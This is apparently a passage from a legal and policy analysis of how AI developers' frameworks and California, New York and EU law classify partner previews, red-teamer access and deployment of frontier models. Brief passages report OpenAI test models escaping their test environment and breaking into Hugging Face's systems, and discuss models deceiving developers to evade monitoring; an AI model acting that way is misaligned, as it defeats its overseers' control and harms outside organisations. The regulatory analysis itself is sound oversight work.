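
Google was consistent in tying its fullest documentation to the finished product, but that doesn't address the critics' concern about people already using the model. Google's defence works only if a model that anyone with the app could open had not yet been released in the sense of its commitments, which is hard to accept. If launches are classified by access, Gemini 2.5 Pro was past the early-access stage on its first day, because any ordinary customer could subscribe and use it. The "experimental" label should not have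 affected that classification.

The word "preview" in Mythos Preview's name means the reverse of what it means in Gemini's. Most of the tests in Mythos Preview's card used the final snapshot, but only selected organisations could use the model.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on 30 November 2026 in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the "general release" of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The headline omits "general", so someone who read only that might think no outsider would get a new model.

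At the same time, Amodei announced that Anthropic is delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as prepared to wait longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by then. He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities.

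These measures cover training, one kind of internal use, and general release. None refers to selected outsiders, so vetted access appears to still be allowed. Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview card supports this reading because it distinguishes general availability from access for partners. The reason for the pause also supports it. The pause is to last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve, and filters matter most when anyone can buy access, whereas Anthropic checks vetted users' identities and intended uses. However, this is an inference from the wording, and Amodei did not announce that partners would get new models during the pause.

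If they do, the gap in the Responsible Scaling Policy will matter more than it did in April. The dispute over Mythos Preview was about the few weeks between the partners' first access and the public announcement. During a pause with no end date, partners could have a new model for months, and whether Anthropic owed a separate risk analysis in that time could depend on what "publicly deploy" means.

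### The three approaches compared

The table applies each developer's terms to the same two kinds of access. Google's entries describe its practice in the spring of 2025.

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main labels | "Publicly deployed" and "internally deployed" | Five types of deployment | "Experimental", "preview" and "generally available" |
| What the labels describe | Who has access, without a definition | Who has access, and for partners whether the version is final | How finished the product is |
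| Partner preview | Unclear in the policy; a "release" in system cards | Limited deployment, if the version is final | Depends on the model's stage, not on the number of partners |
| Outside red-teamer | Unclear; grouped with internal use for safeguards in 2024 | Evaluation, which is part of development | Depends on the model's stage |
| Trigger for a public safety document | Public deployment of a much more capable model, or a finding about an internal one | Closed or open release | General availability, for the technical report |
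| The test case | Mythos Preview: card on the day of the announcement, weeks after some partners had access | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro: card 22 days after launch |

Meta's labels are the easiest to apply. Anthropic published the most about a restricted programme, although its policy is the least clear about whether it had to publish anything.

### How much discretion the developer should have

There is a good argument for leaving labels loose. If a framework treated access by any outsider as public deployment, the developer would owe a risk analysis when the first red-teamer logged in, before she had produced any of the findings it should contain. Companies might respond by inviting fewer testers, or by inviting them later. Early publication about Mythos Preview could also have done harm by telling attackers what the model could do before the partners had begun to fix their software. In its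 policy, Anthropic similarly calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Developers who have discretion sometimes still publish, as Anthropic did with a card of more than 240 pages about a model it was not selling to the public.

The developer chooses the label already knowing the consequences of each choice. Google could explain a missing model card by citing a label it had chosen itself. Outsiders can't hold a company to a term that has no settled meaning, and the company's own staff may not know when they have missed a deadline. The forum post on Mythos Preview sensibly proposes that several disinterested observers should be able to look at a deployment and agree on whether it counts as public.

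Most of the argument for discretion concerns safeguards and the content of reports. A developer can keep discretion over both while fixing the event that makes a report due. Meta's appendix defines partner access in a single line, though this does little for the public while no report depends on it. A workable rule would make the report due when an outsider first uses the model for its own business. This would exempt the three red-teamers and include Glasswing's launch partners from the day the first of them began scanning its own code. If publishing on that day would help attackers, the developer could give the report to a regulator first and publish it once the partners had fixed the flaws.

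## Applying the California and New York definitions of deployment

California law already requires a public report at about the time an outsider starts using a model for its own business. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This definition applies whatever the developer calls the release. Meta's framework, for example, does not promise a public report for a limited deployment, but California would require one if Meta gave a frontier model to a single business partner for the partner's own work.

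Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Which models and developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 concerns foundation models, which learn from broad data and can adapt to many kinds of task. A foundation model is a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it, counting fine-tuning and other material changes. A model trained with less computation doesn't qualify, however capable it is. Outsiders may be unable to check the total because developers don't have to publish it.

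A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have more duties and face fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect. A smaller frontier developer that skips a required report breaks the law, but the penalty clause does not apply to it.

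In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS calls these duties relatively light and the maximum fine "hardly a major disincentive".

### What the definition includes

Deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". One recipient is enough, and the definition does not require payment, public access, or a finished model. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the computation threshold, labeling the model "experimental" would not have let Google delay the report. *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, also describes the trigger as making a new model available to third parties and does not mention public release.

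The exception covers access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The California Legislature did not define "primary purpose" or "third party". It defined "affiliate" but used the word only in the revenue test, so it is unclear whether a developer's sister company is a third party.

"Developing" probably has a narrow meaning here. A contractor that prepares training data for the developer is helping to develop the model. A software firm that fine-tunes the model for its own product is also changing it, but if that counted as developing, the exception would remove most of what "modification" covers in the main definition.

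"Evaluating" is harder to limit, because SB 53 does not restrict it to safety. Suppose a bank gets a month's free trial to decide whether to buy a model. The bank is evaluating the model in the ordinary sense of the word. But that reading would let a developer offer trials to hundreds of companies without publishing anything, contrary to the legislature's stated aim of more transparency. The exception fits the bank best while it runs the model on sample problems. Once its staff rely on the answers in their daily work, they are using the model, even if the bank has not decided whether to buy it.

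### What deployment triggers

A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must include a way to contact the developer and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains the required information.

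"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

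The required report can be short. SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But SB 53 has no provision for delaying a whole report, so a developer can hide sensitive details of a partner preview but not the model's existence.

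A "substantially modified" version of an existing model also needs a report, and each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A reduced-safeguard version might qualify if the developer retrained the model to stop refusing requests, but switching off an external filter hardly modifies the model.

### What applies without deployment

A developer that keeps a model to itself, or shares it only with evaluators, still has duties under SB 53.

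| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Needs deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Before or at deployment | Yes |
| Public safety framework | Large developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | No |
| Summaries of risk from internal use, sent to the state | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
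| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |

A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities, reviews its precautions before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, secures unreleased weights, and manages the risks of internal use. It must also comply with the framework. If a company promises in its framework to publish a risk analysis for every partner preview, it can be fined for failing to do so. A promise in a separate voluntary policy would not expose it to this fine unless the framework includes it.

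The summaries of risk from internal use go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must keep them confidential. SB 53 doesn't define internal use, so access for outside evaluators may be neither deployment nor internal use. Courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, so they could read "internal" to cover everything short of deployment, including evaluators' access. But the word's ordinary meaning excludes use by outsiders. A cautious developer can include evaluators' access in the summary, since the public will not see it.

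Developers must report critical safety incidents however they classify the access, but few incidents qualify. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control that leads to death or injury; and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

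If a model deceives its developer's monitors in an evaluation designed to provoke that deception, such as a red-teamer's test, the developer does not have to report it. The same behaviour during a partner's ordinary work could be reportable. Developers send 15-day reports to Cal OES and 24-hour warnings to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police.

### Red-teamers, government institutes and paying partners

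The three volunteers in the hypothetical case are evaluating the model, so the developer does not deploy it by opening their accounts. Removing the model's refusals makes no difference, because the exception has no condition about safeguards. The required contents of the transparency report support this answer, because a large developer has to describe outside evaluators' role, which it could not do properly if the report were due when they first logged in.

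The volunteers may be less free to speak than the developer's own safety staff. SB 53 bars contracts that stop employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting violations or serious dangers to the attorney general. Outside volunteers are probably not employees, so this protection is unlikely to cover them. They can still report a critical safety incident to Cal OES as members of the public.

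A government institute that tests a model also falls within the exception. An agency that uses the model to defend its own networks does not, because the definition does not exclude public bodies from being third parties. If the agency is federal, another clause may apply, which sets SB 53 aside where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A contract that required the developer to keep the model secret would seem to meet that test, but one that did not mention secrecy would not. The clause does not cover contracts with foreign bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

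A preview partner that pays to use an unreleased model in its own work is the clearest case of deployment, and the report is due by the day the partner gets access. This would still be true if the partner used free credits, because payment is only evidence of the purpose of the access. Evaluators rarely pay developers to test their models, so payment suggests that the access is not for evaluation.

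### Whose purpose counts

Suppose a developer gives a law firm two months of free access to an unreleased model because it wants feedback on the model's mistakes. The firm's lawyers fill in a form about those mistakes every week, but the firm uses the model because it wants its clients' contracts reviewed.

The exception's grammar favours looking at the developer's purpose, because the developer performs the act it describes, "making a frontier model available". The developer also has to know in advance whether to publish a report, and it can't be sure what a partner privately hopes to gain.

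However, the main definition refers to making a model available "for use", and the partner uses it. If wanting feedback were enough to make early access an evaluation, a developer could turn almost any commercial preview into one by adding a feedback form. That reading would defeat much of the purpose of the report, and the instruction to construe the act liberally counts against it.

On the better reading, the developer's purpose counts, but a court should infer that purpose from what the developer arranged and knew. A developer that agrees to let lawyers use its model for live client work has made the model available for that work, regardless of what it wrote on the sign-up page. If it had given them sample contracts with known errors, its claim to be running an evaluation would be much stronger.

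### What "primary" means

The word "primary" allows for a secondary purpose, so a red-teamer who asks the model to tidy up her notes does not turn an evaluation into a deployment. It is harder to decide which purpose is primary when both are substantial.

One method is to count requests by purpose. If nine in ten of the law firm's requests in the logs concerned client work, use looks like the primary purpose. Counting is easy to check, but it can mislead, because a few hours of expert testing may have been the whole reason for the access. Another method is to ask what the developer would have done if one purpose had disappeared. Evaluation was probably the main reason if the developer would have closed the firm's account once the forms stopped arriving, but not if it would have kept the account open to win a customer. This method is closer to the meaning of "purpose", but it requires guessing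 what would have happened.

An earlier bill gives some support to developers who want room for mixed use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed in August 2024, would have required safety checks before a developer used a covered model for anything not exclusively related to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The change from "exclusively" to "primary" suggests that lawmakers came to accept some mixing. The evidence is weak, since Newsom vetoed the bill and its exception also limited what developers could do with their own models.

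The law firm's use is better classified as deployment under either method, unless the developer can show that it designed the two months around the evaluation. It could do that by choosing the tasks, setting an end date, and analysing the forms before deciding whether to launch. Collecting general comments from people who are free to use the model as they like would not be enough, because any software company does that with its customers.

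### When evaluation turns into use

A developer could argue that it makes a model available once, when it opens the account, and that its purpose on that day determines whether the access counts as deployment. This reading provides a clear date for any deployment. It also fits the duty to publish "before, or concurrently with" deployment, which implies that deployment happens at an identifiable moment.

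The opposing argument is that a developer makes a model available for as long as it keeps the account open. Otherwise, a two-week test could become two years of ordinary use without a report. This view is more persuasive because the developer can end access at any time. The developer can also keep the deployment date clear by requiring partners to ask before moving from testing to production, and by publishing the report before it approves the move.

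The developer's knowledge also matters. When the volunteer in the invented case uses her account to review her bank's payment code, she breaks her agreement, and the developer has not made the model available for that purpose. If the developer sees the bank's code in its logs and lets her continue, the access becomes much harder to call an evaluation.

### Project Glasswing

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that the Glasswing companies would get Mythos Preview "so they can test it against their own products". The word "test" is misleading because the partners were looking for flaws in their products. The exception covers evaluating the model, whereas a company that scans its own code with the model is using it.

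If Mythos Preview passed the computation threshold, Anthropic had deployed it by 7 April 2026. It published the system card that day, so the card was on time for any partner that first got access then.

Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic could argue that this earlier period was an evaluation, because it described the access as a limited research access programme and the partners' experience could show how the model performed on large, real codebases before more organisations got it. But Anthropic also wrote that the partners had been "using" the model, and a security firm or a bank benefits directly from finding vulnerabilities in its own software. The early access agreements would settle the question. On the public evidence, deployment probably began before 7 April, in which case the report was late. No California authority appears to have alleged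 this.

The dispute over Anthropic's own policy depended on the word "publicly", which California's definition does not include. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* proposes treating any deployment outside the company as public. California's SB 53 is close to this proposal but makes an exception for developers and evaluators.

When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it did not need a new transparency report for Mythos Preview, because only new or substantially modified models require one. Mythos 5 was a new model, so if it passed the threshold, it needed its own report by the time the first partner received the model.

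### New York's RAISE Act

Commentary on the RAISE Act written before spring 2026 may describe a text that no longer applies. The governor first signed the act on 19 December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a computation-based test for large developers with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

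The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of "deploy" and its exception, so the same test applies to all five cases. The arguments about purpose also carry over, except that New York's bill has no clause requiring courts to construe it liberally. A developer's narrow reading of "deploy" is therefore slightly more likely to succeed there.

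| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the state office agrees to |
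| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Conflict with a federal contract | The contract prevails if the conflict is strict | No such clause |
| State office's power to make rules | Narrow: it may recognise equivalent federal incident rules | Broad: it may add reporting and publication duties |

New York's law applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Previewing a model with a partner there would probably meet that condition. JPMorganChase, one of the Glasswing launch partners, has its headquarters in New York City.

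Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part. They must renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The evaluation exception may not exempt developers from filing, because it narrows only the word "deploy". If a red-teamer in Brooklyn tests a model through a developer's servers in another state, the developer has not deployed the model, but the state could argue that the developer is operating it partly in New York.

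In New York, unlike California, a developer might argue that giving a model to a government agency is never deployment. New York defines "person" to cover individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, and the developer would say that a "third party" must be a person in this sense. The argument is weak, since the legislature could have written "person" and didn't. It would matter most for an agency that uses a model in its work, because the exception already covers one that only tests it.

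The Glasswing launch created no duty under New York's RAISE Act because it came before the law's start date. A partner preview of a new frontier model in January 2027 could require a transparency report under both the RAISE Act and California's law, and a single system card with the right contents would satisfy both.

### Guidance, complaints and enforcement

Neither state appears to have published official guidance on "primary purpose" by early December 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but this duty does not cover "deploy". New York's office could clarify the exception under its broader power to make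 rules.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, describes several basic choices that California still faces, including how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through incident information. It adds that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, so California's choices may matter elsewhere.

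The known complaints concern developers' frameworks, not early access. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

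The group made a second accusation in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group alleged OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control. Both disputes are indirectly relevant to early access. SB 53 legally requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a vague term in a framework, such as "publicly deploy", can become a matter for the attorney general.

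SB 53's reporting threshold leaves a larger gap. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the state, the incident did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can qualify only if the model deceived its developer. The same limit would apply if a model escaped from a red-teamer's computer or a preview partner's network.

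California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not establish a violation.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Under such an amendment, a developer could still give red-teamers access without publishing a transparency report, but it would have to monitor the model for such conduct while they worked.

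## Applying the EU test of placing on the market

The outsider's location matters under the European Union's AI Act, though not under California's definition of deployment, because most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer first supplies the model on the Union market. A partner preview limited to companies in the United States might not trigger those duties, but including a single company in Dublin could.

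The Act has separate rules for models, such as GPT-4o, and for the systems built around them, such as ChatGPT. A developer can place either on the market but can "put into service" only a system. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use by someone else or for the developer's own use in the Union. The duties that matter most to frontier developers come from the rules for models.

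### The test in steps

Under Article 3 of the Act, placing a model on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. An early access programme therefore raises five questions:

1. Is the model general-purpose?
2. Has the developer supplied it to anyone for distribution or use?
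3. Was the supply on the Union market?
4. Was it in the course of a commercial activity?
5. Was it the first such supply of this model?

If every answer is yes, the developer has placed the model on the market, unless an exception applies.

Frontier models easily pass the first step. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicative threshold of 10^23 training operations for a model that can generate language, or images or video from text. That is a thousandth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

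The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that it means making something available. One recipient is enough, and the definition does not require public access.

He considers it unclear how courts will read "on the Union market". The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, offers some help by counting a supply only if the product is intended for end use on the Union market. A developer has probably supplied the model there if it knowingly opens accounts for an American partner's office in Dublin, but probably not if an American user logs in during a trip to Lisbon.

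The Act does not define "commercial activity" either. The Blue Guide defines it as providing goods in a business-related context. Whether a non-profit's activity is commercial depends on factors such as how regularly it supplies goods and what it intends. A developer that lets a bank use a model for free in the hope of a contract is clearly acting in a business-related context. The free credits that made it hard to say whether Glasswing's partners were customers do not affect whether the activity is commercial.

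The last step of the test departs furthest from ordinary usage, because the European Commission treats every version that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as the same model. If a European company starts using a snapshot in its business in March and the finished version goes on sale in June, the developer placed the model on the market in March. If an earlier version from the same run is already on sale in the Union, giving a partner the new version does not place a new model on the market, whatever the developer calls it. Outsiders often cannot tell which case applies, because developers may not publish which releases share a pre-training run.

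### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the market. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The law firm Freshfields lists the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market. A developer can make a model available through a software library, a programming interface, a public catalogue, a physical copy, a cloud service, a web chatbot or a mobile app, or by copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. Using it in some internal processes also counts. Several of these routes are normal for partner previews. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines tie every example to the Union market.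 AWS's gated offer of Mythos Preview, for instance, was a cloud service, so it would fit if any organisation on the allow-list was in the Union.

A model can also reach the EU market inside another company's product. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the original developer is then still responsible for the duties that apply to the model, unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. A preview agreement with an American software firm should therefore specify whether the firm may sell the resulting product in the EU.

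Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer that hands over pre-production units for testing or validation does not place them on the market, provided the units are still in the stage of manufacture. Giving red-teamers a model snapshot is closely analogous, but supplying a finished model that a company uses in its daily work is not, even if the developer calls the arrangement a preview.

### When internal use counts

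A developer's staff may use a model for months before any outsider does. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles), the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission accordingly treats internal use as placing a model on the market at least if that use is essential for a product or service on the Union market or affects the rights of people in the Union.

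Pistillo examines whether the Act covers internal deployment generally. One argument relies on a broad reading of "commercial activity". The EU's deforestation regulation defines a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business, so a developer's use of its own model could also count as commercial activity.

Pistillo finds another argument from Recital 97 more persuasive. Under that recital, a developer also places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff seldom use a bare model. To have it write and run code, they have to give it tools and permissions, which makes it part of a system. He adds that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act would then cover an in-house system built on a narrow, weaker model but not one built on the company's most capable model.

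There are good reasons to doubt the wide reading. Article 2 refers to putting systems into service but not to putting models into service, which suggests that lawmakers meant the duties for models to apply only once a model is placed on the market. If a company's own use were enough, "placing on the market" would hardly differ from "putting into service". In ordinary speech, too, keeping something in-house does not count as placing it on the market. Pistillo acknowledges these difficulties and treats the question as open.

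The carve-out for purely internal processes is also hard to reconcile with his preferred argument. Almost any internal process that uses a model uses it inside a system, so if integration were enough, the carve-out would cover very little. The Commission's position fits the text more easily, but it leaves unclear whether a model that writes training code for a successor sold in Europe is "essential" for providing that successor.

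This dispute matters less for outsiders' access, because a developer that gives a model to a European partner has supplied it to someone on any reading. The dispute can still affect the date of placing on the market. If use by staff in a European office had already placed the model on the market, the partner preview would not be the first supply.

### Exceptions for research and testing

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity regarding a model before the developer places it on the market. Pistillo stresses that this exemption covers work on the model, not research done with it. On this reading, it covers a red-teamer who looks for weapons knowledge in a snapshot, but not a security firm that uses the snapshot to find flaws in its own software.

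Article 3(63) supports the same result, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement from the definition of a general-purpose model. Recital 97 is stricter, because it refers to models used for the "sole purpose" of those activities. The law firm's use of a model to review its clients' contracts would fail that test even though the firm fills in feedback forms, whereas in California the developer could at least argue that evaluation was the primary purpose. A developer could reply that "sole" does not appear in the article, and that a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

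The exemption in Article 2(8) expressly does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains. The Act defines this as temporary testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. A hospital that tried an unreleased diagnostic assistant on real patients could not rely on the exemption. The definition refers to testing an AI system for its intended purpose, so it is unclear whether it covers a model on its own.

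A separate exception in Article 2(6) covers models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. A commercial frontier model does not qualify just because a university gets it early, since the developer did not build it only for science. Pistillo distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research by borrowing from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. On this analogy, a small model that researchers train to be deceptive so they can study deception could be exempt, but a model built to make training runs more efficient could not. He concedes that scale is an imperfect guide, because some scientific experiments, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are very large.

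Suppose one of the three red-teamers in the invented case opens her account in Lisbon. The developer has arguably supplied a model in the Union in a business-related context, but Article 2(8) covers her work, so the model is not on the market. But if her snapshot is a new version of a model that Europeans can already buy, her testing would not come "prior to" market placement, and the developer's existing duties for the model would continue while she worked.

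### What follows once a model is on the market

The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. The table combines the Act's duties for such models with those in the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed.

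| Duty | When | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Without delay, and within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or knowing that the model will reach them | European Commission |
| Appoint a representative in the Union, if the developer is based elsewhere | Before placing the model on the market | – |
| Keep technical documentation | Throughout the model's life | AI Office, on request |
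| Inform companies that build the model into systems | When they intend to integrate it | Those companies |
| Summarise the training content | At market placement | The public |
| Assess the risks and decide whether they are acceptable | Before going ahead with development, supply or use | AI Office, through the Model Report |
| Submit a Model Report | By the time of market placement | AI Office |
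| Report serious incidents | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Developers cannot wait until launch to notify the European Commission, whose AI Office enforces these rules. The Commission expects them to estimate the computation before a large pre-training run begins, and the two-week notification period can start as soon as they know the model will pass the threshold. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes notification as a duty for models "to be placed on the EU market", so a developer with no plans to place its model there could argue that it has nothing to notify.

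In the Model Report, a signatory of the code explains why it judged the risks acceptable. It must also describe how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and how safeguards and risks differ between versions. The AI Office should therefore learn if a partner gets a version with weaker filters. The code allows the report to be delayed by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report.

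The EU's rules suit a confidential preview better than California's requirement to publish a transparency report, because the full Model Report goes to the regulator. But the preview could not remain entirely secret once the model was placed on the market, because the developer would still have to publish a summary of its training content.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

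### Was Mythos Preview on the Union market?

CMS has little doubt that Mythos Preview is a model with systemic risk, since the Act's recitals mention offensive cyber capabilities. It is much less clear whether Anthropic had placed it on the Union market in April 2026.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* cites an Agence France-Presse report that none of the roughly 40 companies with early access was from outside the United States. This favours Anthropic but isn't conclusive, because several launch partners have large European offices and Anthropic has not published where the individual users worked. If Anthropic had opened accounts for a partner's Dublin office and engineers there were scanning code with the model, the supply probably reached the Union market.

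CMS suggests that Anthropic could, if necessary, rely on the exception for research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The exception excludes real-world testing, but CMS thinks this limit probably doesn't apply to Glasswing. That may be right, but the more basic problem is that Article 2(8) covers only activity "regarding" the model, and most partners were working on their own products. This also counted against Anthropic under California's exception. Anthropic has a better defence based on location than on the purpose of the access.

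The Commission's remarks did not resolve the question. On 17 April its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic had committed to the code of practice, and so had to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". His wording suggests that the Commission did not regard Mythos Preview as already on the market, but expected Anthropic to manage its risks anyway. That expectation is consistent with the code, which signatories must apply throughout a model's life, including during development.

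A developer may name a European subsidiary, such as Anthropic Ireland, as a model's provider. That would suggest the developer expected the Act to apply, but would not prove that anyone in the Union had received the model. The Act defines a provider partly by whether it places a model on the market, and naming a subsidiary cannot substitute for doing so.

CMS also suggests that the Act might apply because people in the Union use what a model produces, even if the model is unavailable there. A patch that Mythos Preview wrote in California could easily end up on computers in Germany. But the clause on output, Article 2(1)(c), concerns AI systems. It might bring a partner's security tool within the Act, although the Act has no specific duties for most systems. That would not by itself mean that the underlying model had been placed on the market.

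The case for market placement strengthened on 2 June, when Anthropic extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries. If any of these was a company in the Union using the model in its own business, Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview on the market by the day that company's access began. The public record does not show whether the extension included such a company.

Mythos 5 is easier to classify because it shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic sold Fable 5 in the Union, Mythos 5 was also on the market under the Commission's approach, even if no European had access to that version. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents in September.

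### The European dispute over access

European officials wanted to use Mythos Preview as well as regulate it. By mid-May they had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. On 6 May a European Parliament committee discussed the model without Anthropic, which had reportedly declined to attend because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the committee she hoped Anthropic would follow the code if and when it released Mythos to the general public. Under the Act, however, privately supplying the model to one European company could be enough to place it on the market.

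OpenAI took the opposite approach. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs its work with governments, wrote to the Commission in May offering access to a model that could find and exploit software flaws. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Schaefer (2026) identifies the model as ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber and reports that OpenAI also offered access to European businesses and governments.

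Companies that accept OpenAI's offer and use the cyber version to defend their networks are using it in their business. OpenAI would therefore place the model on the EU market by giving the first European company access, unless it was already there. If the cyber version came from the same pre-training run as a GPT-5.5 model on sale in Europe, OpenAI would have no new placement to account for.

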